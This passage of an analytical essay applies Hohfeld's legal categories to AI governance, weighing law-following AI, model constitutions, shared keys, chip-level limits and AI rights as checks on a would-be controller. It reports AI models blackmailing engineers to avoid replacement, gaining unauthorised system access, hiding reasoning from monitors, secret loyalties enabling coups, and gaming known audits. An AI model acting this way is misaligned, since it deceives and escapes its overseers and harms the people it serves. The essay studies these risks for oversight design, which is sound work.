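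A user who follows Meta's terms is arguably in the position of Hohfeld's landowner before the court issued its writ. Meta has no power to terminate yet, but it will gain one if the user breaks a rule. A user with an Apache licence is safer, because most breaches do not give the developer a power to cancel the whole grant. Neither licence binds a government, which could ban the use of a model regardless of what its developer had agreed to.

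Having a copy of a model gives a user a practical immunity, even without a liberty to run it. If Meta terminates a licence, the user loses that liberty and has a duty to delete the weights, but Meta can't delete them from the user's computer, so the model keeps working. Someone who uses an Apache-licensed model through a hosting company has a liberty that the developer probably cannot revoke, but loses the means to exercise it if the host switches off its servers.

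Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control once they publish the weights, but that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. A recent Chinese model illustrates both points.

The Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. A month later, the model led the open-weight models on one independent index, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Suppose H downloads it and runs it on machines at the printing works. If Moonshot goes bankrupt, or its government orders it to withdraw the model, H's copy will still work. A letter like the one Anthropic received would stop new downloads from Moonshot but could not disable existing copies.

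However, H's copy will not improve unless H can improve it. It also reflects choices Moonshot made before publishing, and H has no claim to a differently trained version or to the next model.

H also needs chips, and a government that can't reach H's copy may still be able to restrict its access to them. Suppose a Chinese company runs its copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro on advanced chips rented in a foreign data centre, and the United States forbids the data centre to supply the company without a licence. The company would keep the weights and the permission to use them but lose the machines it runs them on. If it already owned enough chips, a ban on renting them would not affect it.

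Such a ban could matter even more for future models, since training one usually takes far more computing power than answering a single customer's questions. A copy protects its owner against the withdrawal of an existing model, but whoever controls the chips can still decide how soon a better one is built and who can run it.

### Promises about the company's own conduct

Most people affected by AI have no contract with the companies that build it, only public commitments about how those companies will govern themselves. Some of these commitments take powers away from somebody, while others are only announcements.

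Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust belongs to the first kind. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes trustees with no financial stake in the company who would hold a special class of shares, which would let them choose a growing part of Anthropic's board and eventually a majority of it. Ordinary stockholders have no power to fill those seats, which is a disability in Hohfeld's sense rather than a promise to vote wisely.

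Most changes to the trust need the agreement of the trustees and either the board or the other stockholders, but this disability has an exception. Under what Anthropic called "failsafe" provisions, a large enough supermajority of stockholders can change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required majority rises as the trustees gain more seats. Anthropic explained that the trust was an experiment and might need correcting. That is sensible, but it means the trustees are immune only from the chief executive and most groups of investors, not from nearly all the investors acting together.

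The public cannot enforce Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, so members of the public would have no claim against the trustees if they neglected their purpose of serving humanity's long-term benefit. John Morley, David Berger and Amy Simmerman, lawyers who wrote about the trust's design in 2023, explained that Anthropic can enforce it, as can groups of stockholders who have held enough shares for long enough.

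OpenAI's undertakings of October 2025 have an outside enforcer. OpenAI began as a charity, and it needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, not to oppose its plan to turn its business into a more conventional company. In return, according to the Delaware attorney general's statement, OpenAI agreed that:

- the charity would keep the power to appoint and remove the company's directors;
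- on questions of safety and security, the directors would consider the company's mission and not its shareholders' financial interests;
- the charity's safety committee could require the company to halt the release of a model; and
- the attorney general would get advance notice of significant changes to the company's governance.

Under these terms, investors have no power, in Hohfeld's sense, to choose the directors, the directors have a duty to put safety before profit, and the safety committee has a power over releases. OpenAI cannot cancel the terms alone, as a company could cancel an internal policy. In this respect they resemble the contracts of Bodin's prince. The attorneys general can go to court if they think OpenAI has broken them.

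Both attorneys general hold these claims on the public's behalf, and they can choose not to enforce them or agree to relax the terms. Both are elected, and their successors may care less about AI safety or more about keeping a large employer in the state. A person who feared that a new OpenAI model was dangerous could write to the attorney general but couldn't demand that the safety committee stop it.

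Anthropic's training delay gives other people neither a claim nor an immunity. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted this. Anthropic decided on the delay and can end it, so it is under no disability. Starting training the next morning might have embarrassed Anthropic and misled people who had relied on the announcement, but it would not have broken a duty to the public to wait. The delay is like Ann promising herself, in front of her friends, that she will give up smoking.

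A company that delays is only using its own liberty, but the delay still has value. It has the same effect whether or not anyone could have insisted on it, and announcing it makes it harder to abandon quietly.

A commitment with no obvious legal force can still bind a company quite tightly if the other party has power over it. When Anthropic got Fable 5 back, it made four commitments to the US government: to give officials early access to important new models, to tell them quickly about serious ways around its safeguards, to provide staff and computing power for joint research, and to work on a shared industry standard. Anthropic published these as plans in a blog post that gives no penalty for breaking them. But the government had already shut down Anthropic's two best models with a letter, and it could send another. Anthropic's customers read the same post, but most could only cancel their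 subscriptions if Anthropic disappointed them.

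## What would immunity against a controller of advanced AI require?

AI companies' present commitments leave most people dependent on what those companies, or the governments above them, decide next. People in H's territory would be much more dependent if G became a *controller*, meaning the person or small group that decides what the most capable AI systems do. Suppose AI systems do the work of the territory's police, licensing clerks and power engineers, and G directs the systems' training. H still wants to publish without G being able to close the newspaper.

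### Five conditions

H is safe from G only if five things are true:

1. No rule lets G revoke H's liberty to publish.
2. Someone independent of G judges whether a revocation is valid.
3. The people and machines that would carry out a revocation refuse to do so if it is void.
4. G cannot get the lost power back alone, whether by retraining the machines, replacing them or rewriting the rules.
5. Outsiders can verify all of this.

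H needs each of them, even when the others are in place. For example, if a rule still lets G revoke the liberty, the court will uphold the revocation, and police robots that always follow the law will padlock the printing works. H could even be worse off with these robots than with human officers, some of whom might have refused to enforce a lawful order that they thought unjust.

If the rules deny G this power but G decides what they mean, H is in much the same position as *Apple Daily*, which closed while the Basic Law's guarantee of press freedom was still in force. An independent judge solves that problem, but the ruling has no effect at the printing works if the robots obey G whatever the judge says.

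H has little protection from robots that refuse to close the newspaper if G can retrain them overnight, or from a council's veto if G can repeal it by decree. H is safe only if G, acting alone, could not close the newspaper through any series of steps.

H could be immune even if nobody could verify it. But nobody can see whether a robot would refuse G's order until G gives it, and a secret retraining would leave the robot looking the same. H would have to guess whether the immunity still held, and a cautious publisher would probably keep printing flattering portraits of G.

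H has an immunity in Hohfeld's sense when no rule lets G revoke H's liberty. The other conditions determine whether that immunity has any effect. H can't count on a practical immunity like Canada's against Britain, because G's machines are already in the territory.

### What each proposal takes away

Researchers and AI developers have suggested several ways to limit a controller. The table shows what G would lose under each and who could give it back.

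| Proposal | What the controller loses | Who could restore it | Where it helps most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law-following AI | Machines that will carry out illegal orders | Whoever trains the machines or can change the law | Refusal of void orders |
| A published constitution for the model | Machines that will help with an illegitimate seizure of power, even a legal one | The developer, by rewriting the document and retraining the model | Refusal of void orders |
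| Shared control over weights and computing power | The ability to retrain or run the models alone | The key holders together, or whoever can replace them | Stopping the controller from regaining the power alone |
| Hardware that enforces agreed limits | The ability to use the chips outside those limits | Whoever issues the chips' licences, or can make or alter chips | Stopping the controller from regaining the power alone |
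| Several developers, or widely held models | The ability to keep the best AI from everyone else | A government that merges the developers or restricts them all | Independent judgement and verification |

None of these proposals removes G's legal power to revoke. A lawmaker has to do that, and the proposals can then make it harder for G to ignore the change.

### Machines that refuse illegal orders

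In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose that the law should impose duties directly on AI agents, and that governments should use only agents designed to comply with those duties. Such an agent would serve its principal, the person it works for, but refuse to break the law for them. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), which examines the proposal, traces it to the ordinary law of agency, under which people who act for someone else must still obey the law and answer for breaking it.

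The alternative is what O'Keefe and colleagues call an "AI henchman", which obeys the law only when breaking it would do its principal too much harm. They compare it to Oliver Wendell Holmes's "bad man", who cares only about the consequences of getting caught. A law-following agent would behave more like one of Hart's officials, who treat the law as a standard for their own conduct. Philosophers disagree about whether a machine can accept a rule as a standard, but H only needs the machine to act as if it does.

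If H won an injunction, a henchman would look for a way to close the newspaper without putting G at risk of punishment for contempt, while a law-following agent would treat the court's order as a reason to leave the newspaper alone.

Human officials also refuse illegal orders partly because they fear the consequences for themselves, and a machine has no such fear. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine an American prison warden who forges a doctor's note to stop a disrespectful prisoner's medicine, and the lack of medicine permanently damages the prisoner's eyesight. The prisoner can sue the warden, and the state will probably pay. If an AI warden did the same thing, the prisoner might have nobody to sue. The AI is not a legal person, the staff it deceived meant no harm, and in some states the law protects the state from such a claim.

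For this reason they don't want to rely only on penalties after the event. They propose requiring a government to test an agent before giving it a powerful role, and to use it only if it scores well enough. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, add that an agent must obey the law even when someone instructs it not to. The longer article is more tentative about requiring private developers to pass such tests, since a badly designed approval system could restrict innovation and personal liberty.

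A more basic difficulty for H is that law-following robots follow whatever the law is. If G makes the territory's laws, the robots will stop refusing as soon as G legalises the closure. G might not even need to change the law. In the AXRP podcast episode *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson points out that current US law might allow the military to build robots that simply follow the head of state's instructions.

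O'Keefe and colleagues have a partial reply. They prefer law to a company's own values because, in a country like the United States, several separately elected bodies must agree on new laws and independent courts settle disputes about their meaning. A president who wanted law-following robots to close a newspaper would first have to get past Congress and the courts. This is a good reason to want such machines in a country that already has these institutions, but in G's territory the machines would add little until somebody else could overrule G.

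It is also hard to say what law-following machines should do when nobody knows what the law requires. O'Keefe and colleagues cite a suggestion that military AI could stay out of an ambiguous constitutional crisis and leave it to human soldiers. But this could help G. Davidson told AXRP that a plotter might need only 10% of the machines to be secretly loyal if the other 90% do nothing in a crisis. So H needs most of the police robots to refuse G's order and also to protect the printing works from any robots secretly loyal to G. They could wait for the court's ruling and then enforce it, but they would first need a way to verify any message announcing the ruling.

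Even clear laws may not suit machines. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) warns that some acts are harmless when people do them but harmful when AI systems do them much faster or on a much larger scale. Many laws also depend on intent, which is hard to apply to software. The territory would therefore have to both rewrite some of its rules, such as G's power to inspect printing works, and teach machines to obey them.

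### A constitution for the model

A developer can also forbid a model to help with seizures of power, whether or not they are legal. Forethought recommends putting this in a "model spec", a document that describes how a model should behave and that the developer trains it to follow. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's equivalent, Claude's constitution, tells Claude to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks.

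This covers some cases that law-following AI would miss. Forethought points out that a person can prepare a coup legally, for example by giving a model secret loyalties where that is not a crime. If G legalised the closure of H's newspaper, a model with a good constitution might still recognise the new law as part of a power grab.

A model might fail to refuse an order to close a newspaper if it sees only the order and the address, because closing one newspaper may not look like a seizure of power. Forethought notes that some misuse becomes apparent only across many sessions, and that other misuse looks much like legal activities such as lobbying. It therefore recommends that developers keep logs and have people review them later for patterns, in addition to training models to refuse.

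The strongest objection to relying on a model's constitution is that the developer wrote it and can rewrite it. Legally, it is closer to the laws that Bodin's prince makes for himself than to the charter of H's territory, though its name suggests the latter. A developer can also keep the document unchanged and train another model without it. Anthropic's constitution, for example, did not cover some of the company's specialised models.

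Forethought replies that a leader suffers consequences for removing a safeguard, and that these are worse if the safeguard is well established, if people understand the reasons for it and if it hardly slows anyone's work. Publishing the safeguard also makes them worse, because outsiders can see that the text has changed. The consequences could be enough to stop a chief executive who needs employees and customers, but would do less to stop a controller who no longer needed either.

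### Whether trained values hold

Law-following AI and model constitutions both depend on training a model to refuse in situations that its trainers never showed it. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied how well Anthropic could do this with Claude. They gave models fictional tasks with a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. In one well-known scenario, a model about to be replaced can blackmail the engineer responsible. In others, the model can sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

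Before any extra training, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of these tests on average. The researchers then trained copies of it on different sets of examples. They measured the amount of text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

| Extra training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | About 30 million tokens | 15% |
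| Similar examples in which the AI also explains its ethical reasons | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| A larger set of examples with reasons | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Conversations in which a *user* faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives advice | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

Good reasons helped much more than good behaviour alone. The advice conversations matched the best result with about 1/28 as much text, even though they were quite unlike the tests. They worked well only after Claude rewrote its answers to fit its constitution more closely. Without that rewriting, the model misbehaved in 19% of tests.

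Training on examples that resembled the tests did not improve the model's results on separate automated audits, but training on the advice conversations did. Kutasov and colleagues call the direct method risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much rarer in general. An inspector in H's territory would have the same problem. If G knew which test the inspector used, G could train the robots to pass it, deliberately or not, and passing would then show very little about what they would do when given a real order.

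In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AIs behaving well. The model's rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. In a related test on a smaller model, the benefits of the constitutional documents lasted through further training by reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for harmless behaviour. This test shows that good values can survive training by people who want to keep them, but not that they would survive training by someone like G who wanted to remove them.

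Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. The researchers think the model was then less likely to act as the character their safety training had shaped. This smaller finding should also worry H, because G's police robots would presumably have some other name.

These methods have still produced better models. Anthropic has used them on every production model since Claude Opus 4.5. That model never misbehaved in these tests, but Kutasov and colleagues don't treat this as a guarantee that it never would. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a post adapted from a document for Anthropic's staff, evhub (2025) similarly considers most current language models "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about future ones.

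Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), on the work of the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside models, is less encouraging. Seven months after the experiments with Claude, Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, because the advice conversations may be an exception. But H's safety would depend on how a machine behaves in an unusual situation, when a ruler with apparent authority orders it to do something that a court has declared void. Training on other situations may not carry over to this one.

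Some models have also misbehaved outside fictional tests. In July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security evaluations. The company had deliberately turned off safeguards against hacking, and a mistake in a contractor's setup had given the models internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security, "motivated reasoning" and the models' willingness to do harm in order to finish a narrow task. A police robot with the same weaknesses might reason that G's order was valid so that it could finish its task of closing the newspaper.

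Inspectors may also find it harder to notice such reasoning. Many models write out their thoughts before acting, and developers read these for signs of trouble. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey's team is working on methods for directly examining the activity inside a model. Inspectors would need access to the model's weights to use these methods, and G might not want to give them that access.

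On this evidence, training can make a machine much less likely to carry out a void order, but H should not depend on it alone. Even if training worked perfectly, whoever controlled the next round of training could undo it.

### Several keys

Shared control is meant to stop one person from doing that. Forethought suggests that developers split the work of building a model between different teams, have several people review all the code, and require more than one person's permission to use model versions that lack safeguards. For military AI, it suggests that orders might need approval from several senior officials, and that judges could possibly have a veto.

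It also recommends taking a digital fingerprint of a model as soon as training ends. The fingerprint is a short string of characters that a program computes from the model's weights, and changing one weight would almost certainly change the string. If a court, an auditor and a foreign government each kept a copy, any of them could later check whether G had retrained the robots. A fingerprint can't show whether someone put a secret loyalty into the model during training, so inspectors would also have to examine the training data and code.

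Suppose the police robots will accept a revocation of H's liberty only if three key holders consent, and each would consent with probability 0.1. If they decide independently, the probability that all three consent is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001. If any two are enough, the probability rises to 0.028, which is the probability that exactly two consent (3 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.027) plus the probability that all three do (0.001).

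That is still fairly low for a single attempt, but G may try again. If G asked once a year for thirty years and the key holders considered each request afresh, there would be about a 3% chance that all three would consent to the same request at least once, and about a 57% chance that at least two would. Requiring only two keys is convenient when one holder is ill or has lost a key, but it would leave H much less protected over a long career.

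All these figures assume that the key holders decide independently. If one party directs all three, and that party would consent with probability 0.1, the probability that a single attempt succeeds is again 0.1 under either rule. Two of the keys then add no protection, just as extra overseers add none if they all miss the same disguised revocation. If G, who wants the revocation, directs the key holders, the probability is 1.

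H usually won't know whether anyone is steering the key holders. Suppose there is a 0.1 probability that someone is, and that this person would also consent with probability 0.1. The probability that all three key holders consent is then 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.001, or about 0.011, which is eleven times the figure for independent key holders. Adding two more key holders would reduce it only to about 0.010, while cutting the probability of steering from 0.1 to 0.01 would reduce it to about 0.002. H should therefore care more about who appoints, pays and can dismiss the key holders than about how many there are. South Africa's government got its two-thirds majority by adding senators, and G might similarly replace an inconvenient key holder.

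The most serious practical objection is that shared control hinders legitimate work. Forethought accepts that many of its security measures could reduce productivity. It also notes that researchers often adjust models in their work, and that any adjustment could produce a model that ignores its original rules. The problem would be worse in an emergency. If a fault made the police robots start arresting innocent people, nobody would want to wait for an absent key holder. Chief Justice Latham had a similar worry, that racecourse owners might be unable to clear a dangerously crowded stand.

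One answer is to make stopping a machine easier than changing it. Any one key holder could switch the robots off, but retraining them would require all three. Switching them off would expose H to burglars, and a key holder working with G might do it for that reason. But this would usually be a smaller danger than letting G retrain the robots alone.

### Limits in the chips

Keys to one model's weights don't help if G can train another model on different computers, because G's new police robots might never have had a rule against closing newspapers. Shared control therefore has to cover computing power too, for example through limits built into the chips.

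A chip could be designed to run only models whose fingerprints several parties had approved with digital signatures. If G retrained the police robots, their fingerprint would change and the chips would not load the new version. Chips could also require a new licence every month, so that G could not keep using them after the other parties had withdrawn their approval. Forethought gives technically enforced terms of service as an example of a safeguard that a leader cannot remove unilaterally. In this respect a good hardware limit resembles a disability more than a promise, although G lacks a physical power rather than a legal one.

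A chip can check a signature or count calculations, but it can't determine whether an order to close a newspaper is void. The same model that directs traffic could also break H's presses. Supporters of hardware limits can fairly reply that the chip doesn't need to judge anything, because people decide which models to approve and the chip prevents G from getting around their decision. But this means that hardware protects the key holders' decisions, including their mistakes.

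G might also find chips without the limits. Older chips would keep working, and a state with its own factories could make new chips without the limits or learn to remove them from existing chips. Inspectors could count the chips in known data centres and look for signs of tampering, and it would be hard to hide changes to hundreds of thousands of chips from them. Hardware limits would therefore work better against the head of a company that buys its chips than against the head of a state that makes its own.

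Whoever issues the licences also gains power. If three officials can stop G's models from running, they may also be able to stop the model that H uses to check facts. To avoid exchanging one controller for another, the territory could apply the limits only to very large clusters of chips, which would exempt a newspaper's few machines.

### More than one developer

If several developers build equally capable AI, the others can notice what a controller of one company's systems is doing. Forethought recommends that governments use several independent developers for military AI, so that a secret loyalty in one company's systems doesn't affect every robot. Different companies' models could also monitor each other. Forethought opposes merging AI development into a single national project unless this is necessary to reduce other risks, because there might be nobody outside the project who understands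 its models well enough to audit them.

Better AI would help judges and legislators keep up with those they oversee. Fisher (2025) argues in *Liberty by Design* that new laws alone won't restrain an executive with superintelligent AI, and that legislatures and courts will need AI to extend their oversight while people stay in charge. In H's territory, the judge could use one company's model to search for disguised revocations in rules that G had drafted with another company's model. This would work only if the judge's supplier didn't depend on G.

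The main argument against spreading AI widely is that it spreads dangerous abilities too. A model that could help the court defend itself against G's hackers might help a criminal attack a hospital. Forethought replies that different abilities call for different degrees of sharing. It would share strategic advice widely, but give powerful hacking tools first to people who secure important systems, and monitor their use. It would not share military abilities widely, but would have several government bodies oversee them. Its general rule is that even the most dangerous abilities should not belong to a single person or small group.

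Separate companies may answer to the same government, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in June 2026. Competition between developers therefore protects H better if G runs an AI company than if G runs the state. Foreign developers and downloaded models are harder for G to control, but a model on H's computer can only help H discover what G is doing and tell others about it, not stop a police robot.

### Combining the safeguards

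G's territory could adopt several of these proposals at once. Suppose the charter denies G any power to close newspapers, directly or through other rules, and an independent court with its own AI applies the charter. Two developers supply the police robots, and both have trained their robots to follow the court. Retraining the robots takes three keys, their chips run only approved models, and foreign inspectors check the models' fingerprints every month.

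If G now orders the closure, the robots should refuse, and if a few don't, the others should stop them. G can't retrain them without the key holders. G's best remaining option is probably to secretly import replacements with unrestricted chips. Inspectors who check only the approved robots would miss these, so they would also need to check ports, factories and large users of electricity. A territory that allowed this would give up some secrecy, and perhaps some military advantage, to protect its newspapers.

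G could still succeed with enough help. If all three key holders agreed with G that H should stop publishing, they could retrain the robots together. If the people who can amend the charter also agreed, the closure would be lawful. H would have an immunity against G, but that larger group could still revoke H's liberty to publish. H's safety would then depend on how many people had to agree and whether G could influence them all.

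## Can a grant create that immunity?

G could set up all of those safeguards itself by signing the charter, appointing the court and handing out the keys. It could then tell H that the liberty to publish is now irrevocable. But H would be safe only if G could no longer close the newspaper, and that inability, rather than the grant, would probably be what protected H.

### The dilemma

The doubt can be set out as an argument:

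1. After the grant, G either still has the means to close H's newspaper alone or no longer has them.
2. If G still has them, H's immunity is only nominal. An order to close the newspaper would be void, but the newspaper would stop appearing.
3. If G no longer has them, H is safe because other people now hold the keys and direct the court. H would be just as safe if G had lost those things in a war.
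4. So the grant does not make H safe in either case.

Hobbes argued that a sovereign can't give up a legal power. Even if G can, doing so may make little difference while G controls the machines.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines a similar choice in relations between states. It considers how the United States could reassure its rivals that it would not use vastly superior AI to destroy them as independent countries, since a frightened rival might attack first. The United States could send "costly signals", which leave it able to destroy them but give it more to lose by doing so or reveal its intentions. Or it could give "foreclosure guarantees", which take the ability away.

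If the United States spent a fortune to show goodwill, its rivals would learn little, because a government planning to dominate them would also spend it to avoid an early attack. They would learn more from a deposit that the United States would forfeit if it broke its word. G could similarly place a billion dollars with a foreign bank, to be paid to H if the newspaper closed. But Patell and Guest point out that AI could make today's large sums trivial, and that leaders' aims may change once they have overwhelming power. G might come to see a billion dollars as a cheap way to get rid of H.

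Foreclosure guarantees would be much more reassuring, but they are hard to give. Rivals would have to check every powerful AI system they knew about and rule out secret ones. A system that refused to help with an attack might still help build a successor that didn't refuse. Patell and Guest suggest that each generation could refuse to build a successor that lacked the same guarantee, though they expect this to be extremely difficult.

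They are more hopeful about rivals that are merely uncertain. A rival that doubts whether domination is possible, or expects to catch up within a few years, may need only modest reassurance. H might likewise buy a new press because of G's deposit. The deposit would make G less likely to close the newspaper, but G could still do so.

### Starting an immunity and keeping it going

The argument's conclusion doesn't follow from its third step, because a grant can create an immunity that other people then maintain. In the same way, a builder has built a house even though its foundations now hold it up. If G's grant moved the keys and the court out of G's control, the grant created H's immunity. For example, the British Parliament passed the Statute of Westminster, and judges and officials in the Dominions have maintained their countries' independence since. George III gave Grenada its assembly,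 and Lord Mansfield's court held him to it.

The dilemma is still useful to H because it shows that the wording of the grant is poor evidence of safety, so H needs to know who could close the newspaper today. An arrangement that protects H at first may not keep doing so, since key holders retire and governments can enlarge courts.

Whether words alone can shift power depends on who carries out G's orders. Suppose G's police are human, and G announces on the radio that it no longer has authority to close newspapers. Every officer hears this and knows that the others have heard it. If G changes its mind a year later, each officer has some reason to expect the rest to refuse, and G may be unable to take the announcement back.

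The same announcement has no such effect on police robots that G can retrain. To give up the means of closing the newspaper, G would have to hand over keys, accept limits on its chips or let someone else supply the robots. So as machines replace officials, a grant must include more than words to create an immunity.

The timing of G's grant also matters. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, models a bargain between humans and AI over two periods. In the first, humans can halt the development of more capable AI. If they let it continue, the AI bargains from a stronger position in the second. Humans may halt development even when both sides could have gained from it, because the AI can't credibly promise to share the gains later. A device that bound the AI to its promise would solve this, but the two sides must also bargain over the device, and humans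 will get better terms while they can still halt development.

Mohseni notes that if AI remains a tool, the other party to the bargain is whoever controls it. H and H's neighbours should therefore press for the charter and the keys while G still needs human officers and engineers. Once G needs nobody, it could not be forced to give up its power. It could still do so out of kindness, and the resulting immunity might be just as secure.

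### A ruler who gains by holding back

H might not need G to give anything up if G does better by leaving people alone. *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson, 2025) uses a simple model to argue that even a superintelligence with no concern for human welfare might do so. In the model, the superintelligence wants zinc to make paperclips, humans own the zinc, and it can buy or steal it.

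The superintelligence buys the zinc instead of stealing it if humans can credibly threaten to punish theft, which requires that they lose less by punishing it than by tolerating it. Thompson then supposes that the superintelligence is too strong to punish but has rivals, so humans can move some of their production to a rival's territory. A patient superintelligence takes only part of the zinc, to keep humans from leaving.

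Thompson then removes the rivals, so humans are trapped. The superintelligence may still tax them instead of taking everything, because people who lose all they produce have little reason to produce more. This idea comes from Olson's *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993), which contrasts roving bandits with a "stationary bandit" who takes over a territory and taxes it. A secure autocrat has an "encompassing interest" in the territory's prosperity, but one who expects a short reign often gains more by confiscating.

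Suppose the superintelligence can take *S* units of zinc now and *s* in each later period, or collect a tax of *T* in every period. Let δ be the value it places now on a unit it will receive next period. Taxing pays at least as well as stealing when

T/(1 − δ) ≥ S + δs/(1 − δ), which simplifies to δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

If *S* is 100, *T* is 30 and *s* is 10, δ must be at least 70/90, or about 0.78. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient, because software with backups has no natural lifespan.

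In the bleakest version, the superintelligence meets humans only once. Humans can produce just enough zinc for themselves, which leaves little to steal, and a reasonably patient superintelligence will pay in advance for more. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if humans can't punish the superintelligence, they can't leave, and it is impatient.

Any of these restraints would make H's liberty safer, but none would make H immune. Trapped humans have no moves in Thompson's model and are "at the whim of ASI" (artificial superintelligence). Their treatment also depends on how much tax they yield. If machines took over much of the work and the tax yield fell from 30 to 15, with everything else unchanged, δ would have to be at least 0.94. If it fell to 10, no amount of patience would be enough, because in later periods taxing would bring in no more than stealing. Humans would have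 lost their protection by becoming less useful to G, which could not happen if they had an immunity.

The restraint also covers only what the ruler profits from. A ruler whose income comes from zinc mining has a reason to keep the miners fed, but not to tolerate a newspaper that encourages them to strike.

Thompson adds that a superintelligence might commit itself, for example to a fixed tax schedule, so that people felt safe enough to produce more. G could have the same reason to give H an immunity. But people would produce more only if they believed that the ruler couldn't get out of the commitment, so the ruler would still have to give up the means of doing so.

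Mohseni doubts that the ruler will keep needing people. The model measures an AI's independence as the fraction of its productivity it would keep without human help. If that fraction is θ, an AI that doesn't care about humans will give them at most 1 − θ of the available resources in exchange for their help. Suppose humans need a tenth of those resources to live as well as they did before AI, and less than that to keep working. Trade can then maintain their standard of living only while θ is below 0.9. Mohseni compares humans to horses and mules in the United States, most of which disappeared once farmers had tractors.

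Mohseni assumes, without trying to prove it, that AI will become more independent. New kinds of work might keep people useful, and an AI that wanted nothing they owned might leave them alone. H would then be safe because nobody had a motive to interfere, like Kramer's villagers, who live near a giant with no interest in them.

### When humans are the grantors

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) reverses the roles by proposing that humans grant rights to AI systems. Under current law an AI system is property, so its owner may delete or retrain it. A capable system with its own goals would therefore have a reason to resist, and humans would have a reason to strike first.

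Salib and Goldstein illustrate this with a game in which each side either attacks the other or ignores it. Each gets 3,000 if both ignore each other and 1,000 if both attack. If only one attacks, the attacker gets 5,000 and the other side gets nothing. Each side gets more by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack, although both would prefer peace.

A right not to be switched off would probably not help. It gives AI systems security only by making humans worse off, so an AI system would expect humans to withdraw the right when it became a burden. A contract in which humans and AI systems promised not to attack each other would also fail, because after a successful attack there might be no court left to enforce it.

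Salib and Goldstein instead propose giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue over injuries. An AI system could then design a vaccine in return for computing time, and a court could enforce a bargain of that size. If each trade is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 trades are worth 5,001 to each, which is more than a successful attack would be worth. Humans would keep the arrangement because they gained from it.

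This calculation doesn't discount future gains. If they are discounted, no number of trades may be enough, although Salib and Goldstein say that discounting would simply mean more trades were needed. With a discount factor of δ per trade, endless trading is worth 3/(1 − δ), which exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. If the two sides trade every day, they need to value a gain a year away at about 80% of a gain today, which is easy enough. If they trade once a year, they need to value it at more than 99.94%. The payoffs are only illustrative, but the promise is clearly more credible when trade is frequent.

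In Hohfeld's terms, an AI system with these rights would have a power to make contracts, claims against people who damaged its property, and an immunity against its developer, which could no longer confiscate its earnings. It would have no immunity against the legislature. Salib and Goldstein address the worry that humans might be unable to take the rights back. They reply that people would probably unite to override the rights if AI systems did something terrifying. That reassures humans, but it also gives an AI system a reason to doubt the grant.

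The grant would be credible only if courts were willing to rule against AI companies, lawmakers were slow to change their minds, and the gains from trade continued. Salib and Goldstein also recommend granting the rights early, while humans could still take everything that AI systems produce. Sharing the proceeds at that stage would signal good faith, because humans would be giving up something they could have kept. Patell and Guest's point about changing aims applies here too, since a sacrifice by today's lawmakers is little evidence of what their successors will want.

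Even with these rights, two outcomes remain stable. Both sides may keep trading, or both may attack because each expects the other to. Salib and Goldstein would therefore keep an attack risky, for example with an imperfect off switch or an emergency system that could cripple the production of advanced chips. They would also deny AI systems any right to improve themselves or copy themselves freely. The peace would depend on each side remaining able to hurt the other, so neither would be immune. Salib and Goldstein accept that this peace would fail against an AI so powerful that it had nothing to fear or gain from humans.

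### Mistakes, and the people who can correct them

Suppose that G's grant succeeds completely, and nobody can close H's newspaper. H then prints working instructions for making a deadly virus. The court can't stop the next issue, and the police robots will defend the printing works against anyone who tries. An immunity that nobody can lift protects the holder's liberty, but it also protects the holder's mistakes and any mistakes in the grant. Patell and Guest warn that a technology for permanently locking in how AI systems behave could lock in "poorly chosen or malicious principles" as easily as good ones. It would also stop developers from correcting a system that turned out to be dangerous.

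G could leave dangerous instructions out of the grant, but somebody would have to decide which articles were dangerous. If that person or body could interpret the exception as broadly as they liked, H would be in the same position as newspapers in Hong Kong.

The alternative is to let somebody lift the immunity in an emergency. If five judges can do so, they hold part of the power that G gave up, and H has to worry about who appoints them. A second court could oversee the first, but then H would have to worry about that court. Mohseni makes the same point about laws meant to protect humans from powerful AI: "binding institutions move the alignment question to the enforcer". The officials who license G's chips are also enforcers in this sense.

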